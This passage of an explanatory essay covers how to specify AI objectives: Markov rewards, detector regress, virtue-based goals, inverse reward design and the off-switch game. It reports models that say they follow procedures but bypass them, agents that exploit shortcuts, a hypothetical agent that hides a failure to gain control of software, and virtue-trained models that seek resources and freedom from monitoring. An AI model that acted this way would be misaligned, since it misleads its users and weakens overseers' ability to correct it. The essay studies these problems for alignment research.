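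In each round, the programmers find that the option X that maximises the AI's utility function U is bad, so they add a penalty P that covers it. The highest-scoring option under the new function is often the one most like X that P doesn't cover, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar options score well too.

The argument assumes that the system searches for whatever has the right consequences, that the options are too varied to list all the neighbours of X, and that the designers can't say exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses works because anyone can check that no other square is almost the centre. In chess nobody can list all the good moves, but a program can recognise a win exactly, so its designers don't need to keep adding patches.

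A commenter, Paul, mostly agrees with the argument but doubts that it describes what sensible developers will do. He thinks "Maximise X, but not by these bad methods" looks hopeless, so he expects people to build systems that don't maximise an explicit goal. Yudkowsky replies that such systems will probably still maximise something over a rich set of options. Current practice is somewhere in between. The Qwen Team, for instance, train coding agents on an explicit score and remove shortcuts from the environment as they find them.

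Putting the rule inside the goal doesn't avoid the problem. If C is 0 for every drug on a list and 1 otherwise, then G × C fails to exclude any drug missing from the list, just as a penalty on the same list would. Whether designers list what they forbid or what they allow matters more. Arbital recommends listing what is allowed, so that a new option stays out of bounds until somebody approves it.

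### Scoring the whole history

The final checkout is the same whether the agent wrote the repair or stole it, so a score for conduct has to depend on the steps the agent took. The standard reward in reinforcement learning is *Markov*, which means it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that Markov rewards cannot express some requirements.

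A common safeguard against fraud has the structure of one of their examples. An agent assigns either Ann or Bob to request a payment, then assigns either Ann or Bob to approve it, and nobody may do both. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for choosing Ann or Bob in the first step, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. Then

(a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

The left side adds up the rewards of the two acceptable assignments, and the right side adds up those of the two forbidden ones. If each acceptable assignment earned more than either forbidden one, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal. So no choice of the four rewards expresses the rule.

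The rule becomes easy to express if the state in the second step records who made the request, because the reward can then penalise choosing the same person again. Recording the full history would be impractical, because 50 choices between two options already produce about a million billion possible histories, too many to learn about separately. Designers therefore need a short summary containing whatever the rule depends on, and they have to know in advance what that is.

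Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires exact knowledge of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

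Many ordinary prohibitions can be expressed as Markov rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it can be defined by a list of allowed actions for each state. "Never log in with someone else's password" has this form, and can be expressed by a reward of 0 for every allowed action and −1 for every other action. A Markov reward can't express a requirement to act randomly. If a tax office wants an agent to choose which returns to audit by lot, a Markov reward can make every choice equally good, but then auditing the same person every year is as good as drawing lots.

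### Whose deception, and when

An objective that covers the whole history also has to specify whose conduct counts. Suppose designers tell an agent to minimise deception, and it can prevent five other agents from deceiving people by deceiving one person itself. One deception is fewer than five, so it deceives. Many people believe that deceiving someone is wrong even then, which raises what philosophers call the *paradox of deontology*. If deception is bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to forbid the one deception that would reduce the total.

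The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a case in which Abe could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking of outcomes that everyone shares, Abe should break his. A ranking from Abe's own point of view can give extra weight to his promises, because he has a responsibility for them that he doesn't have for Bert's or Carl's. Such a ranking is *agent-relative*, meaning that it gives different people different aims.

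Making an agent count only its own deceptions still isn't enough, because it may deceive someone today to avoid deceiving five people next year. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes value in this kind of theory as relative to both an agent and a time.

| What the objective minimises | Deceive once to prevent five deceptions by others? | Deceive once now to avoid five of its own later? |
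|---|---|---|
| All deception | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's own deception, at any time | No | Yes |
| The agent's own deception, now | No | No |

An ordinary penalty in reinforcement learning belongs in the middle row. The return adds up the agent's penalties over time, so −1 now is better than −5 later, unless discounting shrinks the later penalties enough. This matters only if the agent expects later penalties, whether from its own mistakes or from ending up somewhere with no honest option.

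Training each action only on its own reward, as short-horizon approval does, gives the bottom row. But an agent trained this way also has no reason to take honest precautions. It might accept a job that will force it to lie next month, because accepting the job isn't itself a lie.

Counting only the agent's own conduct creates another problem, which appears in Yudkowsky's story when the AI builds a machine to give people heroin. An agent that avoids only its own deceptions could get a second program to write the misleading email. Designers can prevent this by also counting what the agent causes others to do. But if they count everything the agent could have prevented, they are back in the top row, and the agent will deceive one person to stop five deceptions. The rule has to distinguish causing from failing to prevent, which people find hard even when judging each other.

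### Can every rule become a ranking?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a theory with prohibitions can always be *consequentialised*, or restated as a theory about producing the best outcome. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing this, which builds whatever features of an action matter in a theory into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a *lexically prior* negative weight, so other considerations count only when two outcomes are equal in this respect. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible theory, and in *Consequentializing Constraints* that an agent-relative theory about outcomes handles such prohibitions better than side constraints do.

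Brown argues that the method has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that everyone shares a single complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an action is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better world. Agent-relative theories don't fit this definition, because they imply that each of two people should prefer the world in which only the other violates a right. This limit affects which theories count as consequentialist, but it doesn't constrain designers, who can give each agent a different ranking.

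His other two limits matter more for machines. Some theories allow dilemmas, in which every available action is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, so a maximiser always has an action to take. If designers want the agent to stop and ask for help in a dilemma, they have to make that an option and rank it above every violation.

The second limit concerns standards that depend on what else is available. Suppose a plan is acceptable if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. If the plans are worth 80, 100 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the plan worth 100 is acceptable and the plan worth 80 isn't. If they are worth 60, 80 and 100, the threshold is 80, so the plans worth 80 and 100 are both acceptable. A ranking would have to put 100 above 80 in the first case but tie them in the second. "Take reasonable care" may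 well be such a standard, since what is reasonable depends partly on the alternatives.

When an agent knows exactly which plans break a rule, the conversion succeeds often enough that the choice between a constraint and a constitutive condition may not affect what the agent does. Under uncertainty, the weights matter. With a lexically prior ban on deception, an agent would give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of misleading someone from two in a trillion to one in a trillion. With a finite penalty of 1,000, it would deceive someone for a gain of 1,001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Seth Lazar, who consequentialises his own theory so that decision theory can handle cases with imperfect information. This makes the calculation easier, but someone still has to choose the weight.

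### The regress

All of these objectives use C as if its value were known. In practice something has to work it out, and this leads to a general argument against tying a target to a condition:

1. A condition can affect what a system does only through a *detector*, meaning something that registers whether the condition holds.
2. The detector is itself a proxy for the condition, so it misses some violations.
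3. Some of the violations it misses score higher than every plan that complies.
4. A search for the highest-scoring plan that passes the detector will therefore choose a violation.

Adding a second condition, "do not exploit the detector", doesn't help, because it needs a detector of its own and the argument starts again.

Suppose a search considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 comply and 100 are violations. The detector catches 90 of the violations and misses 10, so violations are only 1.1 per cent of the 910 plans that pass. But if the best compliant plan scores 80 and the best missed violation scores 95, a maximiser always picks the violation. Someone who checked a random sample of the plans that passed would probably conclude that the detector worked well.

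The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If the scores of missed violations came from the same distribution as those of other plans, the top plan would be a violation only 1.1 per cent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve and missed violations average two standard deviations higher, the top plan is a violation about two times in three. The argument is therefore strong only where cheating makes a task much easier. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of the plans that pass would choose a violation at most 11 per cent of the time, since at most 10 of those 91 plans are violations.

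The first premise isn't always true. If the owner deletes the administrator's password from the settings file, the plans that use it are no longer possible, so she doesn't need a detector for them. The second premise can fail too. A program can compare two copies of a file exactly, so the condition "the agent did not change this file" needs no further checking as long as the comparison itself is secure. The regress stops at conditions like these, but it continues for honesty or reasonable care, which nobody knows how to compute.

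### A condition need only be met

One reply to the regress is that an agent only has to satisfy a condition, not maximize it as it would a target. If the detector gives each plan a suspicion score and passes everything below 0.2, the agent gains nothing by lowering a plan's score from 0.1 to 0.01, so the search doesn't push the detector towards extreme values, where proxies usually fail.

This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument. In the example with 1,000 plans, the agent only had to pass the detector, and it still chose a violation because it maximised the target among the plans that passed. That selects for violations the detector misses if they score higher on the target, even though nothing rewards the agent for fooling the detector.

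The reply does point to an advantage. The owner needs only one good plan, so she can use a detector that wrongly rejects most of the honest ones. Suppose a stricter detector passes just 200 of the 900 compliant plans and none of the violations, and the best of the 200 scores 74. She gives up 6 points compared with the best compliant plan, and the agent no longer cheats. The detector only has to be right about the plans it passes, which is the idea behind listing what is allowed. She gives up more on harder tasks, because the plans a strict detector passes will tend to be familiar ones.

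### Rewarding the process

Conduct may also be easier to check than results. The shop owner might not know for months whether a repair works for every customer, but a log can show within a second whether the agent signed in to another company's server. If so, designers could reward the steps an agent takes, which researchers call *process supervision*, as well as what it produces.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. An outcome reward would give full marks, but a process reward would penalize the invalid step. Here the process reward tests whether the method is sound, so it mainly improves validity by catching answers that were right by luck. A process reward can also test whether an agent followed a required procedure, such as asking permission before opening a file. The reward then acts as a conduct condition, which can matter even when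 the result would have been the same.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies whether AI models follow procedures of the second kind. In a typical session, a user tells a model to open each file individually, and the model agrees but then reads all the files with one batch command. Shin defines the *compliance gap* as the share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which it did so according to the log.

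The study covers 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments, mostly with six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first experiment, each model had 50 files to check. With the plainest wording, "check these files", no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it every time.

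Compliance varied enormously with the task:

| Procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like. Written reasons make an answer look more helpful, but readers can't tell from the answer whether the model masked the personal data first. The pattern fits, but Shin had no access to the training rewards and so couldn't test the explanation directly.

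Telling the models not to read in batches, however, raised average compliance on the file task from 0 to about 66 per cent. Surprisingly, mentioning a deadline the next day raised it to about 75 per cent. One correction during the session restored the procedure in all 30 sessions that used the plain wording. These models could follow the procedure and often did when the prompt stressed it, so the zero compliance reflects a weak default. The study is also the work of a single author, and developers have since released much more capable models.

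When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0 to 75 per cent, though some of that rise is to be expected once the shortcut is gone. The masking task is better evidence that shortcuts don't fully explain the non-compliance, because it had no batch tool and the models still skipped the masking in 96 per cent of sessions.

### What the theorem establishes

Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on the text a model writes, while the value to the user depends on what the model does. If the same text can accompany different behaviour, some policies earn the same reward but differ in value. For example, a model that writes "I read each file individually" earns the same reward whether or not it did so.

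This part is sound, and it applies well beyond text. The owner's tests give the same score to an honest repair and a stolen one, so training on those tests gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Shin's conclusion that models will promise more than they do also depends on an informal argument that agreeable promises earn more reward and that behaviour drifts towards whatever takes least effort. That argument is plausible, but a model that had learned to follow procedures from human examples could keep doing so under the same reward. The theorem also doesn't cover training that rewards the results of actions or the contents of the log.

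A second theorem is about whether anyone could detect the gap by reading a model's answers. The residual is defined as the part of the model's behaviour that the text doesn't predict. If the residual is assumed to be statistically independent of the text, no reader can recover it from the text. This is close to true by definition, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the residual is.

The detection experiment is more informative. Nine people read the text from 29 sessions without seeing the logs, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The majority failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing among three categories would have got about five right, so the raters seem to have been biased towards suspicion as well as short of information. AI models judging the same text were right in 40 to 53 per cent of cases on average, while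 automatic scoring of the logs was right in at least 95 per cent.

Conduct can be much easier to check than results, but only if the agent doesn't write the record. Even then, the record shows actions, not their purpose. If designers rewarded a model for opening 50 files one at a time, it could open all 50 and ignore their contents, which would be the nearest unblocked strategy. Shin planted errors in the files to test whether models had read them. Rewarding models for finding planted errors would encourage careful reading, at least for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

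## Can a goal be defined so that it is promoted only by practising it?

A stolen repair still makes the shop's checkout work, so the owner has to add a condition to rule it out. Some goals need no such condition because they can be achieved only by doing the activity properly. For example, a chess player can't develop a feel for strategy by moving the pieces while the opponent is out of the room. If designers could give an AI system goals of this kind, it would gain nothing by cheating.

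### Candy and chess

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have candy. He gives the child 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to value the analytical skill, imagination and competitive intensity of chess. A child who plays for these things misses out on them by cheating.

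Candy is an *external good*, as are money and status. Social circumstances happen to attach such goods to particular activities, and there are always other ways to get them. *Internal goods* can be had only by taking part in the activity or one very like it. MacIntyre calls an activity with internal goods a *practice*. A practice has shared rules and standards of excellence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that newcomers have to accept them.

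Reward in reinforcement learning works like the candy, since an agent can get the same reward for honest work or for tampering. MacIntyre only hopes that the child will come to care about chess, and he doesn't explain how to make that happen. Even if a coding agent did come to care about excellent programming, the shop owner wants a working checkout, which isn't quite the same thing. The agent might write an excellent new checkout when she needed only one line changed.

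### When the score takes over

People can also move in the opposite direction, from loving an activity to chasing its score. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives this process its name and defines it by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified and often a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

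Two friends of Nguyen's relative wore step counters on a long European holiday and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. Something similar happened to American law students after a magazine began ranking law schools. Before that, students had compared what different schools were for, but most came to want the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Nguyen distinguishes the students from the schools' administrators, who may have kept their old values and chased the rankings because a lower rank reduced donations.

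Goodhart's law usually describes people like the administrators, who pursue a measure for the sake of something else and can still see that the measure has gone wrong. The students have lost much of this ability because they now judge schools by the measure itself.

Using a number doesn't have to end this way. Someone can aim for a daily step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels healthier and change the target if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. He contrasts it with *application capture*, in which people describe their values as before but apply them through the metric. For example, an academic may sincerely say she cares about understanding but judge each of her articles by its citations.

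Better metrics only partly help, because institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere. English land was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people who knew the place could measure it. A distant official can check an acre, but the number of acres doesn't show how many people the land can feed, which is far fewer per acre in a desert than in a valley. Nguyen accepts that standard measures are sometimes useful enough to justify losing such information. Training an AI system creates the same pressure to standardise, since the reward has to score huge numbers of attempts without anyone looking closely at each.

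### Promoting mathematics mathematically

*After Orthogonality* (Grietzer, 2026, The Gradient) builds on MacIntyre to propose goals for AI systems of the form "promote x x-ingly". Someone who values mathematics in this way tries to advance it by doing good mathematics, and someone who values honesty tries to spread it honestly.

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems, but thinks the very best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to more good mathematics, often of other kinds. Grietzer thinks this tendency to produce further good mathematics is part of what makes a piece of mathematics excellent, so he considers it artificial to split Tao's account into a list of valuable results and a theory about what produces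 them.

Such a goal makes sense only if the world meets Grietzer's *material efficacy condition*, which requires that, among actions within the practice, the most excellent are also roughly the best at promoting future excellence. If the condition holds, a mathematician who simply does her best work gives up little of the future she wants for her field. The condition doesn't cover actions outside mathematics, such as raising money, which might help the field more than any theorem.

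"Roughly" allows for odd cases. Suppose a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would be the best thing he could do for future mathematics, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics. The condition can also fail routinely. In a market where every honest seller goes bankrupt, promoting honesty by being honest would reduce it. Designers can't write the condition into an objective, so they have to find out where it holds.

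Grietzer argues that an agent that cares about the future of mathematics should restrict itself to mathematical means because the restriction acts as a filter. Other researchers can refute a paper, but a bribe to an editor bypasses their judgement. When people try to influence a field only through their work, its direction depends on what survives criticism and proves useful, instead of on one person's theory of where it should go. The filter doesn't stop every harmful contribution, and Grietzer concedes that it may not deter an optimiser powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations, because such an optimiser could predict the best path for a field without anyone's criticism.

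### A rule with two caps

Honesty and kindness differ from mathematics in that they apply to everything an agent does. Grietzer treats them as practices all the same, and gives a first attempt at a decision rule for an agent that values some quality x. The agent chooses the action a with the highest

U(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected total x-ness of the agent's future actions, given a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. For example, suppose x is honesty, f is a score out of 10, and g has an upper limit of 3. One such g is g(S) = 3S/(S + 100), where S is the expected total of future honesty.

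The shop's coding agent has failed to repair part of the checkout. If it hides the failure, the owner will put it in charge of all her software, where it expects to have many chances to be honest.

| Action | Honesty now (at most 10) | Expected future honesty, S | Value of S (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the failure and gain control of all the software | 2 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 |
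| Report every detail of the failure | 9 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Report the main points and set up a log the owner can check | 8.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 11 |

An agent that added up honesty over time would lie, because a million outweighs everything else in the table. Under Grietzer's rule, the lie ranks last. The third option ranks first because it gives up half a point of present honesty for a gain of 1.5 in the value of the future. Since g adds at most 3, the agent will never choose an action more than 3 points less honest than an available alternative, however much future honesty it expects in return.

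The cap on the future also reflects how little anyone knows about it. People can judge fairly well whether an act is kind now, but they have much less idea what a powerful optimiser would produce if it tried to maximise kindness over the next thousand years. Grietzer expects the result probably wouldn't be the kindness we want.

The second term gives the agent a reason to take honest precautions, which an objective that counted only present honesty would not. Grietzer suggests that a richer version could add a third term for the honesty of other agents. If that term were capped at 1, the agent could justify only a very small loss of its own honesty, however many lies by others it prevented.

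However, the limit of 3 points applies to each choice separately. Suppose that every day the agent must choose between one action worth 10 points now and 0 later, and another worth 7.5 now and 3 later. It will choose the second every time, because its total is 10.5 rather than 10, and so it will be a little dishonest every day. The limit is also relative to the other options, so the rule lets the agent lie if it ends up somewhere with no honest option.

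### What training would need

Grietzer doesn't test the rule, but he describes how reinforcement learning might produce an agent that follows it. A reward model, probably built from a language model, would rate the x-ness of each action, and the total reward would level off as the ratings added up. He gives four conditions for this to work, stated here for honesty:

1. Rewarding honest actions makes the model more honest in situations it hasn't met.
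2. If acting honestly takes resources and means passing up chances to gain power, some honest actions build up enough useful resources to make up for this. An actor could become president of the United States first and then have her pick of directors. Or she could start in a regional theatre and let good performances bring her better parts.
3. For every ability that developers have to reward, the model can always find a way to improve both that ability and its honesty. The most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep getting better without becoming less nice.
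4. The trained model can serve as the basis for a new reward model that human experts think captures honesty better, and developers can repeat this process.

The third condition looks the hardest to meet, because a coding agent may run out of tasks it can pass honestly. Developers could hold back the tasks it can't yet pass honestly, but they would have to know which tasks those are.

The fourth could spread mistakes as well as correct them. If the first reward model scores flattering half-truths too highly, training will produce a model that is good at producing them, and a reward model built from that model may score them too highly as well. Human experts are supposed to catch this error, but MacIntyre argues that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods, and a system might eventually do mathematics that no expert can follow.

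### Experiments with virtuous models

Two groups of experiments published in June 2026 are relevant to these conditions, though neither tests the decision rule. In the first, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues studied whether ethical training generalises, as Grietzer's first condition requires (*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, 2026). They wrote four *constitutions*, or lists of principles, based respectively on consequences, duty, virtue and subordination to humans. They used a language model to rewrite answers to harmful requests to fit one constitution, then trained a separate small model, Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers.

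Some of the models trained on 500 answers covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 answers about harassment alone or illegal acts alone. The narrowly trained models still became significantly safer on a general test and on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Each also tended to agree with statements that fitted its own constitution. The constitutions that did best with broad training didn't always generalise best from narrow training, so results on familiar cases are a poor guide to which ethical principles will carry over to new ones.

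This is encouraging for the first condition. But the tests measured how models handled harmful requests and which beliefs they endorsed, and a model can endorse honesty yet still lie when lying would benefit it.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compares models trained on three constitutions: one based on Aristotle's virtue ethics, one for a subordinate agent, and a generic "helpful and harmless" one. The virtue-trained models did especially well at avoiding ordinary harms, such as helping with weapons or misinformation. With more training, however, they increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking resources and wanting freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least of this behaviour but were the easiest for users to misuse.

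The virtue constitution explicitly valued autonomy and self-worth, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it became more assertive. Grietzer's own list of virtues includes transparency and *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. He warns that an AI that maximised its own lifetime corrigibility might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible, while one that promoted corrigibility corrigibly would refuse to do so. Nobody appears to have trained such a system, but the experiment is good evidence that it isn't enough to ask for a virtuous agent without saying which virtues it should have. This matters in practice because, as Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn point out, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

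### Where does mathematics end?

If an agent is allowed to promote mathematics only by mathematical means, someone has to decide which actions are mathematical. A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it searches the web for new papers, or when it "harvests Earth for compute".

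The decision rule can give opposite answers depending on where one action stops and the next begins. Suppose an AI system could seize a data centre and use it to prove a great theorem. If the seizure counts as a separate action, it scores 0 as mathematics and at most 3 for the mathematics it makes possible, so it loses to proving a modest result worth 5. If the seizure and the proof count as one action, that action could score up to 13.

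Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries, somewhat as organisms do, but accepts that these won't settle every case. He assigns jobs such as building offices and finding funds to *support practices*, which have their own standards. A couple's therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. Support practices don't solve the problem either, because a therapist AI on Mars could harvest Earth for compute to give one couple better therapy. He concludes that general virtues such as kindness and respect have to govern every practice, so that seizing a data centre would score badly on respect whatever the data centre was for.

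That answer is reasonable, but it relies on respect and kindness, rather than the boundaries of mathematics, to protect everyone else. Designers who specify several virtues also have to decide how to trade one against another. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping these trade-offs explicit instead of combining them into a single reward. MacIntyre's account doesn't settle what counts as a practice either. He includes chess but not noughts and crosses, and farming but not planting turnips, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him vague about where the line falls.

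### A utility function under another name

Grietzer's rule adds up two utility functions and picks the action with the highest total, so a critic could call it ordinary maximisation. He agrees that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, but he distinguishes policies by what that function depends on. Two complete histories of the world might be identical except that the agent tells a lie in one of them. By his definition, a consequentialist agent values the two histories almost equally, whereas an agent that follows his rule for honesty does not, because its own lie lowers the first term of the sum.

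He also doubts that total excellence has a definite value outside a practice. If Aristotle wrote the best philosophy, someone who wants to maximise philosophical excellence has to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of classical Greece. A philosopher can try to write a good paper without answering that question.

Grietzer's distinction explains why his agent would refuse some bargains that a maximiser of future honesty would accept. It doesn't protect against errors in the function itself.

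### Virtue as a motive

Another doubt is whether a virtue can motivate an agent or only describes how an agent with some other motive behaves. Consequentialism offers a general method for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the outcome of each option and choose the best, but loyalty has no obvious equivalent. Programmers could list what a loyal friend does in each situation, but they would never finish the list. If the system instead acted loyally to gain approval, it would stop once loyalty no longer brought approval.

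Part of the reply is that virtue is compatible with foresight. Aristotle's virtuous person has practical wisdom, which includes knowing what an action will lead to. Grietzer's rule also provides a procedure that a more intelligent agent can use to find better options and predict their effects more accurately. But the procedure works only if something can recognise loyalty in situations nobody has described, so most of the difficulty becomes how to rate x-ness.

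Some virtues are easier to specify as procedures than as goals. Suppose an agent has to report how many orders failed each day. If its goal is to minimise the difference between its report and the true number, it could report 50 and then make 50 orders fail. An agent that only counts the failures and reports the total does not have this option.

Grietzer also argues that "promote x x-ingly" is more stable than "promote x", because whatever succeeds tends to grow stronger. When an honest act promotes honesty, its success reinforces honest behaviour. By contrast, a government that promotes democracy with a secret police force strengthens the police each time they report finding an enemy of democracy, and the police may end up distorting the government's aims. The argument is plausible when the means really are honest, but training reinforces whatever scores well, including a lie that the reward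 model misclassifies as honest.

### The rating is still a proxy

The x-ness rating is a measurable stand-in for honesty, so the regress of detectors applies to it as well. Suppose the reward model mistakenly rates the agent's lie about the failed repair 10 instead of 2. The lie then totals 13 and beats the option worth 11. The cap of 10 prevents the enormous errors that make heavy-tailed proxies dangerous, but a wide search can still fail by finding a single dishonest option with a high enough rating.

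In an established practice, later work can expose errors that a single rating would miss. A false theorem might get past a referee, but mathematicians who try to build on it will probably discover the mistake. It is therefore hard to keep faking a tendency to produce further good mathematics. But this check can take years, and training usually needs a score much sooner. The check is also weaker for honesty than for mathematics, because a successful lie may never be discovered.

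A model trained on such a rating could end up with something like application capture, describing honesty in rich terms but judging what is honest by what the reward model scored highly. Nguyen's controlled use of a proxy suggests a remedy, which is to check the rating regularly against the value it stands for. Under Grietzer's fourth condition, human experts would do this. It can work only while they keep an understanding of honesty that doesn't come from the ratings.

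They would also need a way to tell whether the training had worked. *Aligning to Virtues*, which favours virtues as targets for AI systems, concedes that this is harder when a system has more freedom in how it decides. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the literature on virtue ethics for AI has largely failed to explain how to probe a system's dispositions. The shop owner can check whether her agent reported today's failure honestly, but not whether it would have done so if it had had more to gain by lying.

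## Can the objective stay tied to the people it is meant to serve?

Any written description of a value, such as honesty, can differ from what people mean by it. Designers could instead make the objective refer to the people themselves. The coding agent's goal would then be whatever the shop owner wants, and her tests, instructions and complaints would be evidence about that goal.

### Reading a reward in its context

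Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should know what those situations were and work backwards from the written reward to what its designer might have wanted. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

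P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

Here β represents how well the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the true reward need not be one the designer could have written.

In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, so a robot that optimises the reward function as written drives straight through the lava.

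No path in training crossed lava. Alice's proxy would have worked equally well in training whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care, so it gives the robot no evidence about which is true. Suppose the robot treats crossing the lava as equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The short route is worth 8 before counting the lava, and the detour is worth 6.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
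|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Around it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava, because the route through it still scores better on average across the plausible rewards. The robot takes the detour because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it plan for the worst plausible reward. The same caution would make it avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one, so they expect it will be important for the robot to ask the designer.

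In the simulated maps, the robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 raw numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the raw numbers, and the labels didn't depend on those numbers so simply.

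Inverse reward design has the agent reason about the validity conditions. If the shop's agent knew that the owner wrote all twenty tests with percentage discounts in mind, it would know that passing them is no evidence about whether vouchers work. But this requires someone to tell the agent accurately what she had in mind, and the rewards it considers must include one close to what she really wants.

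### The off switch

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible goal, and learns from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple version to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

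Suppose the shop's agent is deciding whether to merge customers' duplicate accounts. It assigns a 60 per cent chance to the merger being worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the merger is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the owner always decides correctly.

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because her veto prevents an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The veto is valuable because it carries information, so the machine would have no such reason to keep a switch working if lightning triggered it at random.

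The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. At 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. The owner also makes mistakes. Let p be the agent's probability that the merger is good, and e the probability that she decides wrongly. Deferring is then worth 10(p − e), acting is worth 10(2p − 1), and deferring beats acting only if

e < 1 − p

So the agent defers only while it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes people would want it not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for a person who first tells the machine her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

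Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose. In the off-switch game, the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the agent has more actions to choose from. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. These two conditions are hard to meet when the person is a busy shop owner.

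### When the agent has learned enough

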